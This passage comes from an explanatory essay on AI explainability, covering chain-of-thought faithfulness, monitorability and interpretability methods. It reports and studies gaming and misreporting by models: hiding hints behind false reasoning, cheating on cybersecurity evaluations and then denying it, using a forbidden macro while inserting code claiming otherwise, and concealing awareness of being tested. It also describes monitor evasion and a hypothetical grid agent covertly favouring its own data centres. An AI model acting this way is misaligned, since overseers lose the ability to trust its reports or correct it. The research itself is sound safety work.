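Rudin's advice is harder to apply to superhuman systems. It suits the mildest form of superhuman reasoning, in which a computer searches millions of possible rule lists and sometimes finds one that anyone can apply but no statistician would have thought of. But nobody has written a page of rules that plays chess like AlphaZero. Yampolskiy considers an AI that limits itself to decisions it can explain, and objects that it would sometimes pass over the best decision. The loss may be close to nothing when the decisions are based on credit records, but on the power grid it could remove most of the reason for using the agent.

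*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights that the company Guide Labs designed to be interpretable from the start. The team compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used them to label over a trillion pieces of text. Just before the layer that chooses the output, the model's computation passes through a layer built from these concepts. The score for each possible output is then an exact sum of contributions, most of which have names.

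On standard tests, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used two to sixteen times as much computing power. Across a series of models spanning a thousandfold range of computing power, the loss in performance from the concept layer stayed small and did not grow. More of the larger models' predictions also went through the named concepts.

So interpretability may require less sacrifice than many people thought, at least for models of this size. But the exact sum covers only the last step. It shows which concepts counted towards the output, while the layers that determine which concepts apply are as hard to read as any others. The library of concepts also comes from human documents, so if a superhuman system relied on a distinction that no person had drawn, that distinction would fall into the unnamed remainder of the sum.

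### How short can a perfect explanation be?

Rudin's point that a perfect explanation would amount to a copy of the model leaves open how long such a copy has to be. Yampolskiy's argument from data compression was an early, informal attempt at this question. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove a theorem about it. They conclude that four things cannot all hold together: a complex task, good performance, an explanation short enough for people to interpret, and complete faithfulness. Leaving out small terms, the theorem is

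E[−log Q(Y | X)] + E[ℓ(X)] ≥ E[C(Y | X)]

X is an input and Y is the right output for it. E means the average over the pairs of X and Y that occur in the system's work. The other symbols stand for the following quantities, all in bits.

- **−log Q(Y | X)** is the log perplexity, which measures how badly the system performs. Q(Y | X) is the probability that the system gives to the right output. If that probability is 1, the log perplexity is 0. If it is one in eight, the log perplexity is 3.
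- **ℓ(X)** is the length of a completely faithful explanation of the system's behaviour on X. To count as completely faithful, the explanation must allow a fixed program to calculate, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the system gives to every possible output.
- **C(Y | X)** is the Kolmogorov complexity of the right output given the input: the length of the shortest program that prints Y when it receives X. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

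The small terms are a fixed constant and a term that grows only with the logarithm of the explanation's length.

The proof turns an explanation into a program. Given a completely faithful explanation, a computer can work out the probability of every output and assign shorter code words to likelier outputs. A standard method makes the code word for Y about −log Q(Y | X) bits long. The explanation, the code word and a fixed decoder together form a program that prints Y. No program that prints Y can be shorter than C(Y | X), so the explanation and the code word together must be at least about that long.

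Suppose the right output is an incompressible text of 1,000 characters. At seven bits per character, its complexity is about 7,000 bits. If the system's log perplexity is 1,000 bits, the explanation needs about 6,000 bits, or about 850 characters, which most people would be willing to read.

The example is typical, because an output's complexity can never be much greater than its length. A program can always contain the whole output and an instruction to print it. The theorem therefore never requires an explanation of one output to be much longer than the output. CK's refusal was a single bit, yes or no, so the theorem requires almost no explanation in her case. For the grid plan, it could require an explanation up to about the length of the plan, which would be too long for anyone to take in.

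The theorem is also weak where superhuman reasoning seems most impressive, because Kolmogorov complexity counts the length of a program and ignores how long it runs. A short program could, in principle, find the best chess move by playing out every possible game. Another could find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by generating every possible Lean text in order of length until one passed the checker. Neither would finish in any useful time, so a right answer can have low complexity and still be extremely hard to find. Suzuki and Wang leave limits on computing time to future work.

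Another problem is that their definition of faithfulness allows explanations that don't show where an output came from. If a system always gives the same output for the same input, then "the output is: refuse" is a completely faithful explanation of its behaviour in that one case, because it lets anyone predict the output perfectly. Suzuki and Wang point out that the theorem can also be applied to the output and the network's internal numbers together. The minimum length of an explanation could then be enormous, but only if the explanation has to reproduce every one of those numbers, which no law requires.

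An explanation of how a system handles every possible input must be at least roughly as long as the explanation of any single case. Suzuki and Wang calculate that even a small language model with 7 billion weights takes up 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year, so reading the weights would take fourteen years. The weights are a perfect explanation in the theorem's sense, but they are useless to a human reader. Probably no perfect explanation of such a model is short enough to read, but the theorem does not prove this.

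The paper's practical advice is sensible, even if the theorem supports it less firmly than the paper's title suggests. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for the purpose, and they want regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete. The theorem does not rule out short, true, partial explanations such as counterfactuals.

### What people do with the explanations

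An explanation that is true but partial still has to help its reader, and early results were encouraging. Ribeiro and colleagues found that people without expertise could use LIME to pick the better of two classifiers. Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including Ribeiro, set a harder test in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), which examined whether explanations help people decide when to follow an AI's advice.

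Participants in the study judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some worked alone, others saw an AI's recommendation and its confidence level, and others saw both of these plus an explanation, such as the words in the review that had most influenced the recommendation. The researchers chose an AI about as accurate as the participants so that each could correct the other's mistakes.

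People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. However, adding explanations did not significantly improve results over showing only the AI's recommendation and confidence score. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. On the whole, they did not lead people to accept good advice more often and bad advice less often, as a helpful explanation should.

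One reason earlier studies looked more promising may be that many of them tested something other than the quality of people's decisions. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*, examined two popular shortcuts. One is to ask people to predict what the AI will decide, which is easier to score than the quality of their own decisions. The other is to ask how much they trust or like the system.

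The participants judged how much fat was in photographed meals, with help from a simulated AI. Some explanations showed similar meals, and others gave a general rule about the ingredients. In two online experiments and a smaller think-aloud study, how well people predicted the AI's answers did not indicate which explanations would help them make their own decisions. Their trust and preferences did not predict how well they performed either. A bank whose customers say in a survey that they are satisfied with its explanations has therefore learned little about whether they could spot a wrong refusal.

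Later evidence supports this. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, and explanations made no significant difference. Results varied considerably, however, and people gained from working with the AI in some experiments, including Bansal's.

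Most of this research concerns tasks that people do reasonably well. Bansal's participants could reread a beer review and see that the AI had missed the sarcasm. The grid's engineers cannot check a fifteen-year plan this way, and if an explanation makes them more willing to accept the plan, it will also make them more willing to accept its mistakes.

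## Reasoning that the model writes down

LIME and SHAP examine a model from outside, after it has decided. A chain of thought is text that the model writes before it answers. This text sometimes shows how the decision forms, but at other times it only justifies an answer that the network had in effect already reached. In either case, a bank employee who reads it may feel that she is watching the decision take shape.

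### How a chain of thought arises

Suppose someone asks a language model for the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 centimetres, and tells it to think step by step. It will typically write that it needs the third side, add 25 and 144 to get 169, take the square root to get 13, and add the three sides to get 30 centimetres. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how the text splits a problem into manageable parts. Each line the model writes becomes part of the input for the next.

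Writing out steps helps only a model that is already good at predicting text. OpenAI tracks this ability by measuring log perplexity on material the model has not seen. Log perplexity is also the measure of error in Suzuki and Wang's theorem, and a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 and could also use a chain of thought productively, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

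Developers then trained models to form their own chains of thought. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, dates the company's first convincing results to mid-2023. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and software adjusts its weights to make the texts that ended in a right answer more likely. In the purest form of this training, the reward depends only on the answer, so the model keeps whatever writing habits lead to right answers.

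In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and several other organisations, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) see written reasoning as an opportunity to monitor models. People or programs rate a model's final answers but not its chain of thought, so the chain of thought may contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Models about to exploit a flaw in their training have written "Let's hack". A second AI system, the monitor, can read this text and block the action or alert a person.

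### Why a model may need the text

The case for taking a chain of thought seriously rests on how these networks work. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, in which results move in one direction only, from earlier layers to later ones. A network with 100 layers carries out 100 rounds of arithmetic, each building on the one before, to produce one piece of text. It can build further on a result from the last layer only by writing the result down and reading it back in at the first.

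Writing T pieces of text therefore increases the longest possible series of dependent steps from 100 to about 100 × T. A thousand pieces allow about 100,000 steps. Without writing, this network cannot do a task that needs more than 100 steps in a row and has no shortcut.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that on hard enough tasks, part of a model's reasoning has to pass through the text it writes. They add that people can usually read this text because models learned to write from human writing. They do not say that all the relevant reasoning appears there. A model could write down a long calculation and leave out a short thought that determined its purpose.

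On easier tasks the model does not need to write out its reasoning, though it may do so out of habit. Korbak and colleagues call this a propensity to think out loud, as opposed to a necessity. If the model's layers have already produced the answer before it writes the text, the text may be a rationalisation, an argument for a conclusion that the model reached in some other way. Such text deserves no more trust than a post-hoc explanation, even though it appears before the answer.

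Researchers can partly tell the two roles apart by changing the text and seeing whether the answer changes. If the model still answers 30 after someone changes the third side to 20, the written steps were not producing the answer. Barez and colleagues describe a similar case in which nobody altered the text. The model works out the third side as 16, then continues with the correct value of 13 without mentioning the correction, so anyone who followed the written steps would get the wrong perimeter.

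Text can also help a model compute without recording anything about the computation. Researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra competition maths problems without letting it write any reasoning, and it got about 77% right. When they added a meaningless count from 1 to 500 after each problem, its score rose by about 12 percentage points, because the added numbers give the network more places to calculate. So even proof that a model needs some text would not show that the text means what it seems to mean.

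### The hint experiments

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions a hint that influenced their answers. They asked each question with and without a hint such as "the answer is C". They then looked at the cases in which the hint changed the answer, since a full explanation of those answers would have to mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in about 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in about 39%.

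In another experiment, the team rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. The models often made up false arguments for those answers instead of saying they had used the hints, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). An older study by Turpin and colleagues influenced models more subtly, by arranging sample questions so that the right option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position on new questions, and their explanations never mentioned it.

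A model might leave a hint out of its written reasoning only because the hint was obvious. That explanation fits less well in a case that Barez and colleagues retell. Anthropic's researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came to 0.8, which led to 4. Its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to find an intermediate value that would fit.

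Korbak and colleagues point out that tests of faithfulness typically use simple questions and do not separate a model's habit of writing out its reasoning from its need to do so. The results therefore do not show how much of the reasoning appears in the text when the model needs to write it out. A figure of 25% also does not mean that 25% of the statements in a chain of thought are true.

### The reply: an unmentioned hint is not a false account

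In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint tests mistakenly count incomplete explanations as false. A network's computation is spread over billions of weights, so any account in words must leave things out. A written explanation may omit the hint and still correctly describe the steps it covers.

They first repeated the hint test on three small open models and found, as usual, that at least 80% of the chains failed to mention a hint that had changed the answer. They then gave those chains other tests. One replaced the whole chain with three dots, and the chain passed if the answer changed, because that meant it had been contributing to the answer. In many settings more than 20% of these chains passed, and in one setting 60% did. Another test altered the model's weights to make it forget a single reasoning step, then checked whether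 its answer changed. For one of the models, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way passed.

Both tests show that the steps affected the answer, but inaccurate steps can do that too. Neither test shows that the steps describe the model's reasons correctly, which is what a reader of an explanation wants to know.

Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try again. If a model produces n chains that follow the hint and c of them mention it, the chance that at least one of k randomly chosen chains mentions it is

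1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n. The fraction is the chance that all k stay silent. When the hint took the form of a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 for one model with 16 chains, while the other two stayed below 0.5. When the hint sat in the formatting of the question, extra attempts made little difference.

The authors take the rise as a sign that compression caused the missing mentions. But a model that mentions the hint at random 13% of the time would also have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. A person who asks for an explanation normally gets one chain, which would probably not mention the hint. The formatting hints showed no improvement, which suggests that some influences hardly ever appear in the text.

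Their last argument is stronger. They traced the hint's influence and found that part of it passes through the written steps, even when those steps never mention the hint. In such cases, the hint changes what the model writes, and that text helps determine the answer.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can exaggerate how unfaithful chains of thought are, but think any notable unfaithfulness is dangerous. They also found that many researchers ignore the problem. Of 1,000 papers on chains of thought from 2024 and 2025, about 22% relied on the text as an account of how the model works, including 14 of 35 papers on medical AI.

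The distinction between false and incomplete explanations matters less for explainability law than for science. CK has a right to learn the procedure that a company actually applied to her data. If an applicant's district changed the decision from approval to rejection, an explanation that lists her income but omits the district is inadequate, even if every sentence in it is true. Zaman and Srivastava have good grounds for saying that chains of thought contain real information about a model's reasoning, but that does not make a single chain a sufficient explanation of a decision.

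### How much a model can do without writing

If a model needs to write down its reasoning only for hard tasks, the value of that text depends on how hard a task must be before the model needs to write. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measure this in human working time in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models questions from 43 sets of tasks, including maths, coding, puzzles and planning, and used prompts and output restrictions to stop the models from writing any reasoning. They also estimated how long each question takes a person with a calculator, pencil and paper, using real times for some questions and an AI model's estimates for many others.

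They then fitted a curve to the results. In a simple form, the chance that a model solves a task that takes a person t minutes is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With a horizon of 3 minutes and k = 1, the model would solve 75% of one-minute tasks and 25% of nine-minute tasks.

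GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes. The horizon had doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, about half as fast as the horizon for software tasks where models may write out their reasoning. Ward and colleagues projected a horizon of about 7 minutes for 2028 and 25 minutes for 2030. They think 3 minutes may be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or whether it is being tested, but probably not to make a complicated long-term plan.

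The forecast for 2030 may already have come true. GPT-6 Astra, which appeared in September 2026, did so well on most of the same tasks that the method could barely measure its horizon. It got at least 98% right on ten of the task sets, and the suite had too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The fitted curve gave a horizon of two and a half hours, with practically no upper limit on the error.

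To get a usable estimate, the researchers who ran this test added ten imaginary task sets, which would take people between 2 and 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The resulting horizon was about 19 minutes, and they gave a likely range of 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate roughly doubles with three imaginary sets instead of ten, and nobody knows whether Astra would fail every two-hour task.

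The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models only on maths. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Astra wrote down no working and still solved problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed problems that take those students about 6 minutes.

These figures are more consistent than they first appear. Ward's suite includes some tasks that Astra does very well and others that it does poorly. Astra's horizon is well under a minute on KenKen, a number puzzle, and about 24 minutes on competition maths, with a margin of error from 17 to 41. AISI's figure for maths is near the top of that range. Both teams also relied on estimates of how long people need. The jump is similar in size too, from 6 minutes to 40 in AISI's tests and from 3 minutes to between 15 and 40 in Ward's. At one doubling a year,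 a sevenfold increase would take almost three years, but GPT-5.5 and Astra came out in the same year.

The exact horizon is uncertain, but the raw scores show a clear increase. Without written reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 39% of a set of competition maths problems, and Astra solved 77% of the same set.

### Better prediction, less need to write

Part of the reason lies in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before any reinforcement learning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI found that models that predict text better after pretraining, as measured by lower log perplexity, can do more reasoning without writing it down. Some changes to the network's design have the same effect. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as the models become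 more intelligent, though they call their measures imperfect stand-ins for monitorability.

A better predictor can presumably do more of the reasoning in a single pass through its layers. To find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, a weak model has to write that 25 and 144 make 169, while a strong one can go straight to the answer. If so, the progress that first made chains of thought useful, around the level of GPT-4, is now making them less necessary.

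The network's design sets how many steps fit between one piece of text and the next. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, notes reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes. If the 100-layer network looped five times, it could carry out 500 dependent steps before writing anything. Other researchers are working on models that reason entirely in internal numbers and might write nothing until they answer.

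Cost also discourages written reasoning, since every piece of text takes computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study by OpenAI, suggests replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model can match the larger one's performance and is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power overall. A company that answers millions of requests a day therefore has an obvious reason to prefer the larger one.

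According to Free Press Journal, Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, and not pass them until they have a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Nobody has agreed to such limits yet, and it would be hard to know in advance which level of perplexity is too low, because OpenAI did not foresee which abilities would appear at which level.

### What overseers gain from reading it

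A monitor needs enough evidence to notice that something is wrong, but not a complete account of a decision. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how far people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. A chain of thought can be useful evidence even if it leaves a good deal out.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitors which read chains of thought did far better than monitors which saw only actions and final outputs. Longer chains were easier to monitor. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) that monitors' detection rate for hidden side tasks rose by more than 50 percentage points when they could read GPT-5's reasoning. The gain was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which monitors caught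 very often anyway. They could read only summaries of that model's reasoning.

Later results are worse. OpenAI says in its documentation for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, that the model's chains of thought contain less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than those of earlier models. In one of AISI's simulations, a newer version of Astra checked records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. Exame reports that the newer version missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it could also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison covered or why the monitor did worse. A plausible chain of thought may have made bad actions look reasonable, much as explanations led the people in Bansal's experiment to accept bad advice.

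Some misconduct takes so little thought that it may never appear in a model's written reasoning. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity tests each, and all five sometimes cheated, often without reasoning about it in the chain of thought, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). When the testers asked afterwards, the models admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time.

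*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's technical report (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Recent models are also better than older ones at controlling what their reasoning reveals when told to, and in some tests they are better at evading monitors.

The decline is not inevitable. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. The quantity they reward is mutual information:

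I(C; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | C)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the output Y before anyone sees the chain C, and H(Y | C) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A chain that would suit any output equally well scores zero. Bakker and Anwar tried this on three models whose chains had become less useful to monitors, for instance because training had shortened them, and monitoring improved in every case. The reward does not depend on a monitor's verdict, so it does not directly encourage the model to write chains that a monitor would approve. The training also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses from models whose chains were intact. It is an open question whether it would work on a model like Astra, which can do so much without writing.

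### Whether people could read it

Even a faithful chain of thought, one that contains the model's actual reasons, could be illegible. Training a model only for right answers does nothing to keep its reasoning in plain English. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which language models trained this way drifted away from plain English, and they expect the risk to grow as companies put more computing power into reinforcement learning. In the extreme case, a model could use familiar words with meanings that nobody could decode.

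*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a mild example of hard-to-read reasoning, a note that Astra made while solving a puzzle game: "L8: hub q2 (8↓). Lengths: 14=1…". ARC Prize, which runs the test, explains that the note records the level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of some mechanisms. Few people could guess this, but anyone who knows the game could learn the notation in a few minutes, and shorthand is a problem for monitors only if nobody can explain it.

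Developers could reward readable reasoning directly, but this may make the text less faithful, because the model learns to write steps that look sensible whatever the rest of the network is doing. Bakker and Anwar's method avoids that pressure, but mutual information does not guarantee legibility, because a private code can carry as much information about the output as an English sentence. Developers can also train models to write solutions that a weaker reader can check, though such a solution need not record how the model found the answer.

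Superhuman reasoning may also be too long for people to follow, even when every step is in plain English. Thousands of people can read Lean, and any one line of the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis would give them little trouble, but no one can follow all 17 million lines. A faithful chain of thought for the fifteen-year grid plan might likewise consist of clear sentences, each comparing two substations or two winters, but run to more pages than the engineers could read before they had to decide. They would probably ask another AI system for a summary. That summary would be a post-hoc explanation, so they would again have to ask whether it was faithful.

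A problem that may be worse than length is that the reasoning might depend on a pattern in the network's behaviour that no engineer has noticed and no word describes. The agent could invent a word and define it, and the engineers might learn to use it, as the grandmasters learned from AlphaZero's solutions. But the engineers may find this harder, because the grandmasters were four of the best players in the world and studied one idea at a time.

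The engineers might still learn something from a text whose argument they could not follow. To find out whether the agent was securing electricity for its own data centres, they would need to find the sentence that mentioned those data centres, even if they did not understand why the plan was cheap. A search program could help, and one such sentence would be a good reason to stop the plan, however brilliant the rest was.

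They could not conclude much from finding no such sentence. Working out a fifteen-year plan takes far more than 40 minutes of human thought, so with present designs the agent would have to do much of the calculation in the text. But preferring one site for a new line because it suits the data centres takes only a moment, and the agent could do it without writing anything.

CK's phone contract is a much simpler case. A clerk could decide it in a few minutes, so a model could decide it without writing down any reasoning. A company could still have the model write a clear paragraph about her address and payment history. But the model would not have needed the paragraph to reach its decision, so she could not assume that it contained the actual reasons.

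## Reading what happens inside the model

If the grid agent can favour its own data centres without writing anything about it, the engineers will have to look for that preference inside the network. Interpretability research studies a model's weights and internal activity to find out how it computes its outputs. Unlike brain scientists, interpretability researchers can record every number in the network exactly, change any of them, and rerun the same case as often as they like, but they have difficulty working out what the numbers mean.

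### Features and circuits

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called an activation. Some of these numbers have an obvious meaning on their own. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, recounts that researchers in the 2010s found individual numbers that tracked quotation marks or line length. But many others respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many numbers that correspond to something recognisable, such as French text or a request the model will refuse.

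In the simplest case, a feature is a direction. Each number in the activation gets a fixed weight, and the weighted sum is the strength of the feature. A network can represent more features than there are numbers in an activation, because only a few features are active at once and their directions can overlap. To separate them, researchers train a second, simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, which learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a handful of them. Someone then labels each direction after reading the texts in which it is strongest.

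A circuit is a set of connected features that together carry out a task, with some features activating others until the model produces an output. For example, the two parallel calculations that Anthropic traced in a model adding 36 and 59 form a circuit.

### Testing a claim by changing the network

A feature's label is only a guess based on correlation. A feature may be active whenever the text is French even though the rest of the network doesn't use it. To test this, researchers change the feature and see whether the output changes.

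Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, tried this on GPT-2 small, an old language model with 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Munigety ran the model on sentences like this and on copies with two different names. The next step was patching: copying the output of one component from the first run into the second. The result is a recovery score:

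recovery = (Δ_patched − Δ_copy) / (Δ_original − Δ_copy)

Δ is the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John". A recovery of 0 means that the component made no difference, and 1 means that it restored the full preference for "Mary". One component in a late layer had a recovery of 1.02. It belongs to a circuit that other researchers had already mapped, so the method found a component that it should have found.

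The results for features were less clear. A sparse autoencoder produced features that each responded strongly to one name. Switching them off lowered the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. But when Munigety switched off fifteen at once, the model still chose correctly 98% of the time. The features most specific to one name also tended to affect the output least. In reworded sentences, the features still activated but had much less effect on the answer.

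This is one researcher's work on a small model, but the lesson probably applies to larger ones. Suppose the grid's engineers found a feature representing the agent's data centres. If switching it off moved a power line in the plan, they would have good evidence that the data centres had influenced the plan. If the plan stayed the same, the agent might still be favouring the data centres, because other parts of the network could carry the same information.

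### Natural language autoencoders

A dictionary of labelled features describes an activation as a list of labels and strengths. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) tried to get whole sentences instead. They used two extra language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

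1. The researchers record an activation h from a middle or late layer while the original model reads a text.
2. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives h in the place where a word would normally go. It writes a few short paragraphs describing it.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only those paragraphs. From them it produces a list of numbers ĥ, its estimate of h.
4. Training software compares ĥ with h. It adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the error, and uses reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that led to small errors.

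The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation, E is an average over many texts, and ‖ ‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. A reconstructor that always output the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The idea is that if someone can rebuild an activation from a description, the description must contain much of the information in it. But a description can score well without being true or even readable, because the two copies could develop a private code. In early experiments, some descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on another Claude model's guesses about what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of various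 text snippets. After this change, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so they probably contained little hidden code.

The researchers also tested whether a description matched something the model used. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a rhyme that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, before the model had written any more, the description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house".

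Some of the findings had practical uses. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Descriptions of the model's internal activity referred to a Russian-speaking user long before the first Russian word appeared, in one case before the message had mentioned vodka. This led the team to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

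In another case, the model had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate method that traces features supported this. A user who read only the reply would have thought the number came from the tool.

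The descriptions can also reveal things missing from a chain of thought. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview once used a macro, a kind of programming shortcut, despite instructions not to, and added a line of code stating that it had not used one. Its written output didn't discuss this, but the descriptions of its activations referred to misleading the grader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 recognised safety and ability tests as tests. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, the descriptions indicated this recognition in more than 5% of the records. In seven of those ten sets, the model's own text never mentioned it. The method also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing tests.

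The grid's engineers would be looking for unwritten considerations like these. In a test closer to the engineers' problem, the researchers used a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in how a program scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigating this model found the underlying motive more often when they had the autoencoder, even when they could not search the model's training data.

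### Descriptions that are false

Natural language autoencoders often generate false claims. When Opus 4.6 read a passage about Korean historical records, the autoencoder's description named a particular chronicle that the passage never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent test of the method, quotes figures for Anthropic's autoencoder showing that 64% of claims about a text's theme were plausible, compared with 28% of claims about a particular person or thing and 24% of claims about details. More training did not reduce the share of false claims.

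Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise readers to trust themes more than details, and to give more weight to a claim that appears in the descriptions of several neighbouring words. When they deleted claims one at a time, the reconstruction was worse on average after they removed a true claim than after they removed a false one, but the difference was too unreliable to show whether a particular claim was true.

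Claims about what the model is planning or suspects matter most to an overseer, but they are harder to check than claims about the text, which a reader can compare with the text itself. Anthropic's team therefore used the descriptions as leads and confirmed them by other means, such as finding the faulty training data.

Another reason for caution is that a high reconstruction score is weak evidence that a description is true. In the independent test, the experimenters trained autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and started one of them with deliberately false guesses. It explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the 70% for an autoencoder with a normal start, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Even with the normal start, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning.

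One possible reason is that both autoencoders usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the reconstructor may need little else. The false claims may also follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn to decode. Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 produced far more plausible claims than either of these, so the results may not carry over fully to large models.

For now, a description of this kind would be a poor way to give CK, the phone customer, the explanation she is owed. It might correctly mention creditworthiness but then name an address that was never in her file. Describing the grid agent's work this way would also take too much computation. The verbalizer writes about 500 pieces of text for every activation, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every activation in a record longer than about 10,000 pieces.

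### What the field cannot yet do

Other methods also have problems. Barez and colleagues report that much of what models do still has no known mechanism. Methods that need little computing power, such as training a simple program to detect one property in the activations, give only a rough picture. Tracing circuits in detail can need more computing power than is practical for the largest models. Many recent models also send each piece of text through only some of their parts, so patching one layer can change which parts the later layers use. This makes it hard to tell what the patch itself did.

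A tool that works on familiar inputs may also fail on unfamiliar ones, and the grid agent's engineers would most need the tool when the agent did something new. Researchers also have no agreed way to compare tools. One group measures how well its features rebuild an activation, while another measures how much of a behaviour its circuit accounts for. Several mechanisms can fit the same behaviour, and the choice between them depends partly on how much detail the researcher wants.

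Researchers who use sparse autoencoders are studying an approximation of the model. Two networks can produce the same output in different ways, so finding no sign of deception in the approximation doesn't show that the original has none. Barez and colleagues add that a capable model might learn to distribute its computation in ways that published methods can't detect. They also say the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer is largely untested, and they recommend using interpretability alongside other safeguards.

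More research could ease most of these problems, but it would not help if people were incapable of understanding how a model solves a problem.

### Explanatory optimism

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) conjecture that people can understand the algorithms a neural network learns for handling new cases. They call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that without it, trying to explain networks through their inner mechanisms would be hopeless.

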